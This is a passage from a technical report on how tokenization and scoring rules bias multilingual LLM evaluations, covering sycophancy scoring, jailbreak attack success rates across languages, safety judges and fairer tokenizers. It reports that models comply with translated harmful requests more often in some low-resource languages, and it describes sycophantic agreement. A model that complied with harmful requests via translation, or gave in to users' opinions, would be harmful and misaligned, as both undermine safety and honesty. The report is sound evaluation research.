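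Among questions that Qwen 2.5 7B first answered correctly, it gave in most often in English (64 percent) and least often in Japanese (10 percent). English is presumably its strongest language, so this result conflicts with a simple rule that less training text means more sycophancy. The study included no language with little training text, so it doesn't contradict the gap that Shah and colleagues found.

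### Other ways to score the same replies

EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* compares four rules for choosing between prepared replies based on their log-probabilities: the total, the average per token, the average per byte, and the total minus the reply's log-probability without the prompt. EleutherAI's widely used testing library leaves out the average per token because that score depends on the tokenizer.

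Comparing replies by total probability avoids dividing by token counts but favours the shorter reply, and the size of this bias can vary by language. If one reply is seven words longer and each extra word adds 3 bits of surprisal in English and 8 in Lao, the longer reply is penalised by 21 bits in English and 56 in Lao. This bias raises the measured sycophancy rate if the sycophantic reply is the shorter one and lowers it if it is the longer one.

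**Averaging per byte** works better for comparing two replies in the same language than for comparing perplexity between languages, because a script with three bytes per character lengthens both replies alike. But spelling still affects the score. If "yes" and "no" each have a negative log-probability of 3 bits, the average is 1.0 bit per byte for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", so the score favours "yes". In French, equally probable *oui* and *non* tie because both have three bytes. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. It proposes a score with an explicit assumption about how likely each length is, which removes any bias that grows in proportion to length. This score would not remove the advantage of repeated words.

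**Subtracting a reply's surprisal without the prompt** corrects for wording that is common or rare in any context, but not for repetition. In the earlier example, both replies would have a surprisal of 120 bits without the prompt. The prompt lowers this by 50 bits for the agreeing reply and by 20 for the other, so the agreeing reply still gets the better score.

Subtraction can also favour long replies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense estimated each topic name's starting probability from empty inputs such as "N/A". When they corrected the totals this way, Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 over eight datasets fell from 54.2 to 15.4, because the correction favoured long names. When they averaged per token first, F1 rose to 63.5. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that, in a model that reads images and text, either correction had little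 or no overall benefit. Both corrections helped when the shorter answer was right and hurt when the longer one was.

**An uninformative control pair.** The researcher scores the same two replies again after a prompt that contains the same words but expresses no opinion. If A disagrees and B agrees,

$$\text{effect of the opinion} = (S_B - S_A)_{\text{no opinion}} - (S_B - S_A)_{\text{opinion}}$$

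A positive value means that the user's opinion made agreement relatively more likely. In the copying example, the difference is −30 bits with both prompts, so the effect is zero, as it should be. The effects of length and wording cancel because the replies are the same with both prompts. The subtraction has to use totals, because averages would give the two replies different weights. A value of zero could mean either that the model resisted the opinion or that it failed to understand it, so the test also needs the absurd replies.

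A researcher can avoid the length problem by showing both replies as options A and B and comparing the probabilities of the two letters. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) recommends lettered options for models trained to follow instructions, like all six of Shah and colleagues' models. But weak models may fail at the format. In Biderman and colleagues' tests on science questions, lettered options raised Mixtral's accuracy from 56.7 to 81.3 percent but lowered that of GPT-NeoX, an older model, from 38.0 to 26.6 percent, which is close to guessing because most of the questions had four options. A model that handles the format in English could fail the same way in Khmer. Researchers would also have to test the replies in both orders, in case the model prefers one letter.

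## Refusal and jailbreak rates across languages

In a jailbreak test, researchers send a model harmful requests and measure the share it complies with, called the attack success rate. To compare languages, they send the same requests in translation. If the rate is higher in Yoruba than in English, the model's safeguards may be weaker in Yoruba, but the difference can also come from how the test handles replies.

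Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B got very different results in Yoruba. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent the model 75 requests in each of six languages and had a classifier label the replies safe or unsafe. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, sent it 385 requests in each of 18 languages and counted the replies that a judge did not classify as refusals.

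| Attack success rate | High-resource | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaikwad | 0% (English) | 9% | 9% |
| Ifebi and colleagues | about 8% (average of five languages) | 15% | 100% |

The requests, translators and judges also differed. But the results are fairly close in Hindi and far apart in Yoruba, where the model's replies are probably weaker. Differences in how weak replies were treated are therefore a likely cause of the gap.

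### From request to rate

To measure refusal and jailbreak rates across languages, researchers translate the requests, generate replies up to a fixed number of tokens long, have a judge label each reply, and calculate the rates from the labels. The judge is usually another language model, and it is often given the reply translated back into English.

Translation can change the meaning of a request. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 requests that native speakers translated into nine languages, which is still in use. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that other native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions and found notable problems or worse in 11 percent. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so even a helpful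 answer would be harmless.

Token counts affect the results most directly through the limit on reply length, which Ifebi and colleagues set at 512 tokens. At Serval's premium of 2.63 for Hindi with the Llama 3 tokenizer, 512 Hindi tokens hold about as much as 195 English ones. The limit could distort the rate in either direction. If a reply opens with general remarks and reaches the harmful details later, the limit cuts off the details and the reply looks safe. If a model starts to answer and then declines, the limit cuts off the refusal. Ifebi and colleagues did not try other limits, so the size of the effect is unknown. A larger study described below used a limit of 8,192 tokens, which in Hindi hold about as much as 3,100 English ones, and this should make the problem negligible.

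### Judges outside English

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels, usually with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.96 for their judge, GPT-5.2, in English and 0.80 to 0.83 over ten languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.64. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study that found very low agreement in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Judges can also refuse to give a label. In early tests for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70 percent of judgments on unsafe native-language prompts failed or were blocked.

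A weak judge does not simply add noise. If $r$ is the true rate, $d$ the share of harmful replies that the judge detects, and $f$ the share of other replies that it wrongly calls harmful, then

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,d + (1 - r)\,f$$

Suppose a model behaves identically in two languages but the judge is worse in one of them.

| | True rate | Harmful replies detected | False alarms | Measured rate |
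|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 95% | 1% | 5.7% |
| Other language | 5% | 70% | 10% | 13.0% |

The judge misses more harmful replies in the other language, but the measured rate still more than doubles. There are 19 harmless replies for every harmful one, so false alarms outnumber misses.

Safety judges may wrongly label garbled replies as unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes models that could no longer write normal answers after narrow fine-tuning. Llama Guard labelled many of their incoherent replies unsafe, including single characters. The study did not compare languages, but a judge could mislabel a model's poor Yoruba in the same way.

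### What counts as success

Suppose 100 English requests produce 90 refusals and 10 harmful answers. In another language, the same requests produce 40 refusals, 10 harmful answers, 30 fluent answers to misread requests and 20 garbled replies.

| Rule | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply that is not a refusal | 10% | 60% |
| The same, leaving out garbled replies | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful answers among all replies | 10% | 10% |
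| Harmful answers among refusals and harmful answers | 10% | 20% |

The model gives the same amount of harmful help in both languages, but the measured gap ranges from 0 to 50 points depending on the scoring rule. The first rule counts confused responses as compliance. The third counts them as safe, so a model too weak to answer looks as safe as one that declines. Gaikwad found this problem with 25 requests for copyrighted text and excluded them from the results. The model reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so its failure to comply in Yoruba did not show that it was refusing. A later version with better Yoruba could have a higher measured compliance rate even if its tendency to refuse had not changed.

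Some studies therefore label such replies separately. Deng and colleagues have a category for invalid replies, and *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models, labels harmless replies to misunderstood requests "safe by accident".

Ifebi and colleagues filtered out incoherent replies, and nearly all replies passed. But their filter checks only the language, the character encoding and a minimum length, so it can't detect a fluent answer to the wrong question. It may also let broken text through. In a study by Oppong and colleagues, native speakers reported frequent repetition in Llama and Qwen 2.5 replies in low-resource languages, and Qwen often switched languages in its Twi replies. The 100 percent rate in Yoruba therefore probably includes many useless replies.

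Oppong and colleagues considered judge-based rates too unreliable for these languages, so they calculated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its translation. They reported both the average log-probability per token of the best-matching refusal and the total probability of all the refusals on their list.

| Language | Average log-probability per token | Probability of a listed refusal |
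|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.28 | 0.18% |
| Hausa | −1.56 | 3.57% |
| Swahili | −1.74 | 0.22% |
| Twi | −2.51 | 0.23% |

Refusal is most likely in Amharic when measured by the per-token average, but least likely when measured by total probability. Oppong and colleagues prefer the average because they believe it corrects for differences in tokenization. But as with perplexity, dividing by token count tends to favour finely split text, and they describe Amharic as the most fragmented language. The total probability avoids that division but misses refusals worded differently from the scored text, so a value near 1 percent does not mean that the models complied 99 percent of the time.

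### Rates in 2023 and 2026

Deng and colleagues first tested ChatGPT on 15 requests, machine-translated into 30 languages. Unsafe replies rose from about 11 percent in high-resource languages to 55 percent in low-resource ones. Those 15 requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and were designed to get past safeguards. The full MultiJail set gave much lower rates:

| Unsafe replies, 2023 | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
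|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

The low-resource group consisted of Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. ChatGPT's rate was 28.3 percent in Bengali, which implies an average of 8.3 percent in the other two, both written in Latin script. This 20-point gap is consistent with a tokenization effect, since the tokenizers of the time split Indic scripts very finely. But GPT-4 used the same tokenizer as ChatGPT, and its gap was only about 4 points, with rates of 12.7 percent in Bengali and 8.9 percent on average in Swahili and Javanese.

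Zhang and colleagues reran MultiJail on 61 configurations of newer commercial models, with ten replies per request. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 percent, and 22 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of Anthropic's Claude. Many are the same model at different sampling settings, so counting configurations makes the pattern look more common than it is. Grok complied with 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Incomprehension does not explain this gap. Only 2.2 percent of Grok's replies showed signs of it, and correcting for those replies changed the rates by less than a percentage point.

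To separate possible causes, Zhang and colleagues modelled the probability that model $j$ replies safely to request $i$ in language $L$:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of refusing the request is $\beta_i$, $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty added by the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of this request in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ is larger for requests that distinguish well between safer and less safe models. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variance in $\tau$, though severe mistranslations were over-represented among its extreme values. The equation has no term for token counts, so if splitting Bengali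 text into many small tokens made all Bengali requests harder to refuse, the effect would appear in $\gamma$ or $\delta$, mixed with the effect of scarce safety training.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) is the widest recent comparison of open models. The researchers turned 200 English requests into as many as 15 variants each in 60 languages. Their judge counted only unsafe compliance as success.

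| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| French | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Albanian | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| Greek | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| Bengali | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 25.1 |
| Amharic | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Yoruba | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
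| Zulu | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

Qwen3.5 complied with less than 1 percent of harmful requests in every language except Zulu. It refused only 3.5 percent of similarly worded harmless requests, so it was not refusing everything. OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused 32 percent of the harmless requests. That figure is probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label for only 65 percent of the items they checked. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, almost never complied with harmful requests in English but complied with a quarter of them in several other languages.

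### Testing token counts against the rates

Olmo complies more often in Albanian (25.8 percent) than in Amharic (7.8 percent). If extra tokens were the main reason for failed refusals, we would expect the opposite, because Amharic has its own script and a very high premium in Câmara's measurements, while Albanian uses Latin letters.

The high Albanian figure probably doesn't come from the judge misreading ordinary refusals as unsafe. The same judge marked only 0.3 percent of Qwen's Albanian replies as unsafe, so it wrongly flagged at most that share of them. Olmo's low rate in Amharic is harder to interpret. Olmo may understand too little Amharic to give harmful help, and if so, the splitting of Amharic text into many small tokens could be part of the reason it looks safe.

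Languages in which Olmo often complies are more informative. Its compliance rates are nearly equal in Albanian, Latvian and Lithuanian, which use Latin script, and in Greek, Bengali and Urdu, which do not. To show how the pattern varies between models, this report averages the rates in the published table over all the translated languages except Serbian, which has two scripts.

| Average attack success rate | Latin script | Other scripts |
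|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 8.0% |

Only Llama has a large gap. Tokenization could contribute to Llama's failures, because script is a rough guide to token counts and Yoruba, where Llama's rate is highest, takes many tokens despite its Latin letters. But Llama complied as often in English as it did on average in the non-Latin scripts. It also complied with 11.5 percent of requests in Turkish but only 1.2 percent in Hungarian. Both languages use Latin letters and build long words from many suffixes, so token counts are unlikely to explain this tenfold difference.

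Neuwinger and colleagues also kept the tokenizer fixed while training Llama 3.1 8B further on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages. The average success rate on the 200-request set fell from 15.9 to 2.0 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5 to 5.3 percent. The improvement was about as large in the 16 languages absent from the safety data as in the others. For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, success fell from 21.5 to 2.9 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent, so part of that improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

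Splitting text into small tokens evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to refuse. But it might make refusal harder to learn, or weaker when there is little safety training. Lowering the rate with more training doesn't rule out either possibility.

### Detecting harm and refusing it

A model that complies with a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm but still complied. *Minionese* tries to distinguish the two. Ifebi and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart with the same structure and length for each of 385 harmful requests, then translated both sets into 17 languages. They grouped the 18 languages, including the original, into four tiers by the amount of training text, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The benchmark also contains altered versions of the requests, but the results below are for plain translations.

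Llama's average success rate rose from about 8 percent in the top tier to over 70 percent in the two lowest. Qwen's reached 96 percent in Swahili and 90 percent in Scottish Gaelic. The pattern does not follow script, since those two languages use Latin letters, while Llama's rate in Hindi, which is written in Devanagari, was only 15 percent. Besides the counting rule, there is another reason to treat the figures with caution. The paper gives Aya an average of about 35 percent for plain translations in the lowest tier but also describes it as 95 percent compliant there, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

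The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations after each request. Its AUC was at least 0.85 in the upper three tiers, even in languages where the model often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached 0.5, the value for guessing, in the late layers. The researchers also measured how strongly each request activated the direction associated with refusal in English. For most low-resource languages, this activation was below their threshold for refusal. They found no case in which the model failed to refuse when a strong harm signal reached the refusal mechanism.

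Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models often detect harm in the third tier without refusing, but fail to detect it in the lowest tier. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. A successful probe shows that the activations differ between the two requests, but the difference could come from individual words rather than a judgment that the request is harmful. The model also may not use that information.

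The Yoruba result also casts doubt on the 100 percent success rate. If the model's activations barely distinguish a request for violence from a request for peace, the model may not have encoded the meaning of either one. That would explain why it didn't refuse, and its reply might contain no harmful help.

### Does fragmentation cause failed refusals?

The explanation that Shah and colleagues proposed for sycophancy, that refusals learned in English fail to activate on finely split text, could also apply to harmful requests. The argument then needs four premises:

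1. The tokenizer splits harm-related words into more pieces in the affected languages.
2. The splitting weakens the signal that the request is harmful.
3. The weaker signal fails to trigger a refusal.
4. The model still understands the request well enough to help.

The first is likely for languages with a high token premium, and unusual spelling can split such words even in English. But a premium is an average over ordinary text, and the words that make a request harmful may be rarer than other words or more often borrowed from English. None of the studies above counts how often the tokenizer splits them.

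The evidence for the second premise is indirect. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split the same test questions more finely than the tokenizer normally would. Performance generally fell, with severe losses in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque, while English was among the more stable languages. Because the text and the model stayed the same, the splitting caused the loss. However, these splits were rare or absent in the model's training, whereas Amharic is always split into fragments, so a model can learn from them. The test also measured performance on school science questions, not recognition of harm. *Minionese* finds weaker harm signals in low-resource languages, but it relates them to training text, not token counts.

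The third premise, that a weak refusal signal leads to missing refusals, has the best support. In *Minionese*, weak activation of the refusal direction was associated with compliance, and Ivanova's experiment with Bashkir and Tajik, described earlier, showed that strengthening that activation restores many refusals. This evidence supports the premise regardless of what made the signal weak.

The fourth premise holds in some cases. Oppong and colleagues describe a Mistral model that complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. But Swahili has a fairly low token premium, so the example is weak evidence for an argument about fragments. The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with the second, because splitting has to damage the model's recognition of harm more than its understanding of the request. That is possible if refusal requires a strong signal and answering does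 not. Showing it would require testing the same requests in one language and one model, and no study has done so.

Uneven safety training explains most of the same facts without relying on tokens. It accounts for high jailbreak rates in Latin-script languages such as Swahili and for the large improvement when Llama received multilingual safety data. *LSR* (2026), a test in West African languages, found that refusals held up better in Yoruba than in Igala, which would be expected if refusals depend on how much of each language is in the safety training data. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and attributed weaker safety in these languages to uneven pretraining, a lack of native-language examples of preferred replies, and poor transfer between languages. Multilingual safety training was rare until recently. In *The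 State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined 24 leading models with published reports and found that 20 supported many languages, but only five reports mentioned multilingual safety training and testing.

Training coverage does not explain everything either. It does not obviously explain why Grok fails most in English, and the gains in 16 languages without safety data show that a model does not need examples in every language. Developers rarely publish how much safety data they used per language, so researchers often infer coverage from the amount of web text, which is correlated with token counts.

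Comparing the same language across models would help isolate the effect of tokenization. The prompts used by Neuwinger and colleagues and the tokenizers of the open models they tested are public. If fragmentation matters, a model should do worse than its own average in languages that its tokenizer splits unusually finely compared with other tokenizers. This comparison would hold each language's content, script and amount of web text constant, though differences in safety training could still affect the result.

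## Fairer tokenizers and models that read bytes

The corrections so far adjust the scores without changing the tokens. A developer building a new model can instead change how it reads text, so that other languages need about as many tokens as English for the same content. Several designs come close to this, though with some drawbacks. Equal token counts would fix some comparisons between languages, but not all.

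### Merging for the worst-off language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair in the whole training text, and that pair is usually English. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, change only how the algorithm picks each merge:

1. Encode a small set of parallel sentences with the merges learned so far, and find the language that needs the most tokens.
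2. Count neighbouring pairs in that language's training text only.
3. Make the most frequent pair a new token, and apply the merge to the text of every language.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary is full.

In the twelve-word example from the first section, the first merge was *t* + *h*, which occurred 11 times. Suppose the parallel text consists of *he* and its Portuguese translation, *ele*. Split into single letters, *he* is two tokens and *ele* is three. The new rule therefore merges a pair from *ele* first, although that pair occurs only once.

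To measure inequality, the team used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. If language $i$ needs $c_i$ tokens for the parallel text, $\bar{c}$ is the mean and $L$ the number of languages, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2 L^2 \bar{c}}$$

The value is 0 if all languages need the same number of tokens, and 0.25 for two languages that need 10 and 30 tokens.

With 30 languages and 128,000 vocabulary entries, the new rule lowered the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007, while the total number of tokens for the parallel text hardly changed. A hybrid version, which picks the first half of the merges in the ordinary way, lowered it to 0.015. A version that picks merges using a target compression rate for each language instead of parallel text lowered it to 0.040.

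Foroutan and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. The model with the hybrid tokenizer scored higher than the one with the ordinary tokenizer in 14 languages and lower in 6, but most differences were within the margin of error. The comparison is not very informative in some languages because the models had barely learned them. In Bengali, for example, both models scored slightly below chance, so the benchmarks could not have revealed any harm from the hybrid tokenizer. The team reports no task scores for the most equal version.

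### The price in mostly English text

In an independent test, *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) found clearer drawbacks. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 million sentences, almost 90 percent of them in English and the rest in ten other languages used in Southeast Asia. BLEU, in the last row, measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

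| | Ordinary | Parity-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.220 | 0.028 |
| Average token premium | 1.73 | 1.24 |
| Tokens in the training text | 72 billion | 82 billion |
| Training time | 68 hours | 87 hours |
| HellaSwag (English) | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| XCOPA (reasoning, several languages) | 61.0% | 58.7% |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 |

The training text took 14 percent more tokens, presumably because merges that went to languages such as Khmer and Lao were no longer available for English. Foroutan and colleagues counted tokens on text with equal content in every language, which gives English much less weight than it has in the training text. Translation from English also got worse, even though its output is in the languages that the tokenizer is meant to help.

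The Gini coefficient can also understate how much a tokenizer favors English. If ten languages all needed 1.24 times as many tokens as English, the coefficient would be only 0.016, because the ten would be equal to one another. The premium over English also rose with vocabulary size, from 1.15 at 45,000 entries to 1.25 at 135,000. The rule always helps the worst-off language, but it doesn't stop English from gaining more.

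### Separate vocabularies and shorter encodings

In a 2025 study of single-language tokenizers, Arnett and colleagues suggest giving each language its own vocabulary size. For each language, they fitted a curve relating vocabulary size to token count, then chose the size predicted to encode the FLORES text in 56,000 tokens. This removed most of the variance between languages, and letting merges cross spaces also reduced it. They estimate that combining the two changes would work better still, but did not train tokenizers with both. They also trained no language models and warn that very long tokens might leave a model too little computation for each piece of text.

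*MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) combines separate tokenizers for 21 languages, each with 8,000 entries, into one model with a shared vocabulary of about 120,000. Each document is split by the tokenizer for its language. A model with a billion parameters did better with this method than with Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 of the 21 languages. Part of the gain may come from training the tokenizers on the same mixture of languages as the model, since ordinary tokenizers trained on that mixture also beat Llama 3's in most languages. Giving every language 8,000 entries also conflicts with the finding that languages need different vocabulary sizes to reach equal token counts. Another limitation is that no single tokenizer is right for a message that mixes languages.

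Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, change how text is encoded before tokenization. UTF-8 uses 24 bits for a Chinese, Thai or Hindi character, but 8 of them only mark where the character starts and continues. UTF-16, another standard encoding, stores the same character in 16 bits, but also uses 16 for every English letter. Their proposal keeps UTF-8 for characters that take one or two bytes and uses UTF-16 for the rest. The two encodings use separate sets of 256 symbols, so a decoder can tell them apart. The text "GPU性能" then takes 7 symbols, compared with 9 in UTF-8 and 10 in UTF-16. Byte-pair encoding runs on these symbols as usual.

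The change helps most where a tokenizer has learned few merges. With a vocabulary of 32,000, Santali, an Indian language with its own script, went from 341 tokens per sentence to 223, while English stayed at 31. Santali's premium therefore fell from 11.0 to 7.2, which is still very high. Over 204 languages, the Gini coefficient fell by 6 to 14 percent with vocabularies of 16,000 to 64,000, but by only 1.9 percent with 256,000. In small language models trained from three random starting points, the new encoding did not consistently change how much bits per byte varied between languages.

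### One byte, one token

A byte-level model doesn't need a learned vocabulary, because every byte is a token. Languages therefore don't compete for vocabulary entries, but each language's token premium becomes its byte premium. Arnett and colleagues cite a byte premium of 3.94 for Shan, which is much lower than the 15.05 of GPT-4's 2023 tokenizer but still far from equal. Across Kim and Jung's 204 languages, plain UTF-8 bytes had a Gini coefficient of 0.208, hardly lower than the 0.218 of an ordinary tokenizer with 32,000 entries. Their mixed encoding lowered the coefficient for bytes to 0.150.

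Bytes also differ in how much information they carry. In *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) point out that all Georgian letters begin with the same byte in UTF-8, while Chinese characters begin with one of six. Once a model has recognised a text as Georgian, it can easily predict the first of each letter's three bytes. An average over bytes includes these easy predictions, which biases it towards languages that need many bytes. Perplexity has the same bias for a byte-level model, because it is 2 to the power of the model's bits per byte.

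*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared byte-level models with token-based models of up to 3 billion parameters. The byte-level models predicted text better at the same number of parameters, but worse at the same training compute, because they process several times as many positions. They also benefited from two training techniques that the token-based models lacked. On a test of spelling and word manipulation, the byte-level model with a billion parameters scored 99.6 percent, and the token-based model of the same size scored 76.4 percent.

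Byte-level models seem to form word-like units of their own. When one such model copied English words written without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. Researchers then made 7 of its 28 layers work with averages over groups of about four bytes, and its task scores hardly changed. A researcher who patches activations in a byte-level model would therefore still have to find the positions where the model has assembled a word, and these may be harder to find in Khmer than in English.

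### Learned groups of bytes

Many byte-level models save computation by grouping bytes into patches and running most of their layers once per patch. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models which don't group bytes do better on character tasks but are slower and use more memory.

The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches, using a small auxiliary model that predicts each next byte to set the boundaries (*Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, 2026). Patches are short where the next byte is hard to predict and long where it is easy, with an average of about four bytes. If the auxiliary model has seen little Lao, it will be uncertain almost everywhere and cut Lao into many short patches.

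Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Patches had an average premium of 2.87, compared with 1.73 for tokens from ordinary byte-pair encoding. The patch premium was 3.38 for Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai, and 2.36 for four languages in Latin letters. Three of those four, Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog, are written almost entirely in one-byte letters. Bytes per character therefore can't explain their premium, and grouping bytes into patches must have added to the inequality.

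A model converted from reading tokens to reading bytes can inherit inequality from its old tokenizer. *Bolmo* (2025) introduced a method for this conversion, in which the new model learns where to end its patches by imitating the old tokenizer. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) examined a version of Qwen3 8B converted this way and found that it kept at least 97 percent of the old token boundaries in each of 18 languages that the Qwen3 tokenizer splits finely. Most of the converted model's layers therefore still process text in nearly the same fragments as before.

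Kim proposes deleting the cuts that fall inside a written character, such as a consonant with its vowel sign, before the model learns to imitate them. In 17 languages, this would reduce units per character from 6.10 to 2.25 times the English figure. These ratios come from the cuts that the model would learn from, not from a trained model, and they are per character rather than for equal content.

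The encoding affects how well a model can learn such boundaries. In Hindi, a vowel sign that continues a character and a letter that starts a new one begin with the same UTF-8 byte, so a program that reads only one byte ahead often can't determine whether the character has ended. For small predictors making this decision, the error rate, averaged over both kinds of error, was 8.76 percent with UTF-8 and 0.06 percent with Kim and Jung's encoding, which puts the more informative byte first.

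Grouping bytes can also reduce inequality if developers design it to do so. Arnett and colleagues cite MAGNET, a 2024 model that divides text more evenly across languages by using a separate boundary predictor for each script.

### From equal counts to fair comparisons

Suppose a tokenizer gave every sentence and its translation exactly the same number of tokens, $n$. For total surprisals $S_A$ and $S_B$,

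$$\frac{S_A}{n} < \frac{S_B}{n} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S_A < S_B$$

If a sentence and its translation always had the same number of tokens, perplexity and sentence-level surprisal would always rank the two languages the same way. An untrained model would also give both versions the same total surprisal, because its total depends only on the number of tokens and the vocabulary size. Equal token counts would remove two of the distortions described earlier, but a translation could still contain more information than the original.

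None of the tokenizers here comes that close. Parity-aware byte-pair encoding balances the languages' total token counts over a set of sentences, but the counts for individual sentences can still differ greatly between languages. In this example, the model assigns both versions of each sentence the same surprisal, and both languages need 40 tokens overall.

| | English tokens | Bits per token | Translation tokens | Bits per token |
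|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (40 bits) | 10 | 4.0 | 30 | 1.3 |
| Sentence 2 (60 bits) | 30 | 2.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Both together | 40 | 2.5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Average of the two scores | | 3.0 | | 3.7 |

The original and its translation get the same score as whole texts, but a researcher who scores each sentence and then averages the scores would conclude that the translation is harder. In a forced choice between two replies, the same imbalance could reverse the result.

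Translations with equal token counts can still have misaligned positions, as in the English and Japanese questions about capitals, which had five tokens each. A word's effect can also be divided among more tokens in one language than in the other. For example, a translation can match the English total but split the word for "dreadful" into four tokens, if it uses three fewer tokens than the English elsewhere.

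Tokens may also differ in how much meaning they carry. Jang and colleagues trained small byte-level models on four languages, using up to 12 encodings for each. Shorter encodings clearly helped in Chinese and Korean but made little difference in Georgian and Tamil, even when one encoding was about seven or eight times as long as another. Jang and colleagues suggest that this is because a Chinese character or Korean syllable carries meaning by itself, while a Georgian letter carries little. If so, making sequences equally long across languages would not make each position equally informative.

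Lee and colleagues also tested MYTE, a tokenizer that gives short codes to stems and endings. Its average premium was almost the same as that of parity-aware byte-pair encoding (1.23 and 1.24), but it produced over three times as many tokens from the same text. The model trained with MYTE was better at translating from English (14.8 against 11.4 BLEU) but close to guessing on a story-completion test (50.6 against 56.7 percent). Tokenizers with nearly the same premium can therefore suit a language very differently.

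A new tokenizer also doesn't add training text for languages that have little of it. Only about 10,000 of the 100 million training sentences in that study were in Lao. Even with equal token counts, the model would have trained on almost nine thousand English sentences for each Lao one. Meister notes that the fairness measures in *TokEval* compare how many tokens each language needs, not how well models perform in each language.

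### Models already in use

Someone evaluating a deployed model can't choose its tokenizer. The model has learned a vector for each entry in its vocabulary, and a different tokenizer would produce entries it hasn't learned to use. Developers fix the tokenizer before training, and the later versions that follow instructions and refuse harmful requests inherit it, as Altıntaş and Raffel point out.

Existing models can be converted to some extent. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds tokens for missing characters to an otherwise frozen model and tries to limit the loss of quality. Bolmo's method changes more of the model and requires further training. If a converted model refused more harmful requests in Hindi, that would suggest that tokenization had contributed to the original's failures, provided the further training was not the cause. But because either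 method produces a different model, the new refusal rate would not describe the model that people are using.

### Experiments with replaced tokenizers

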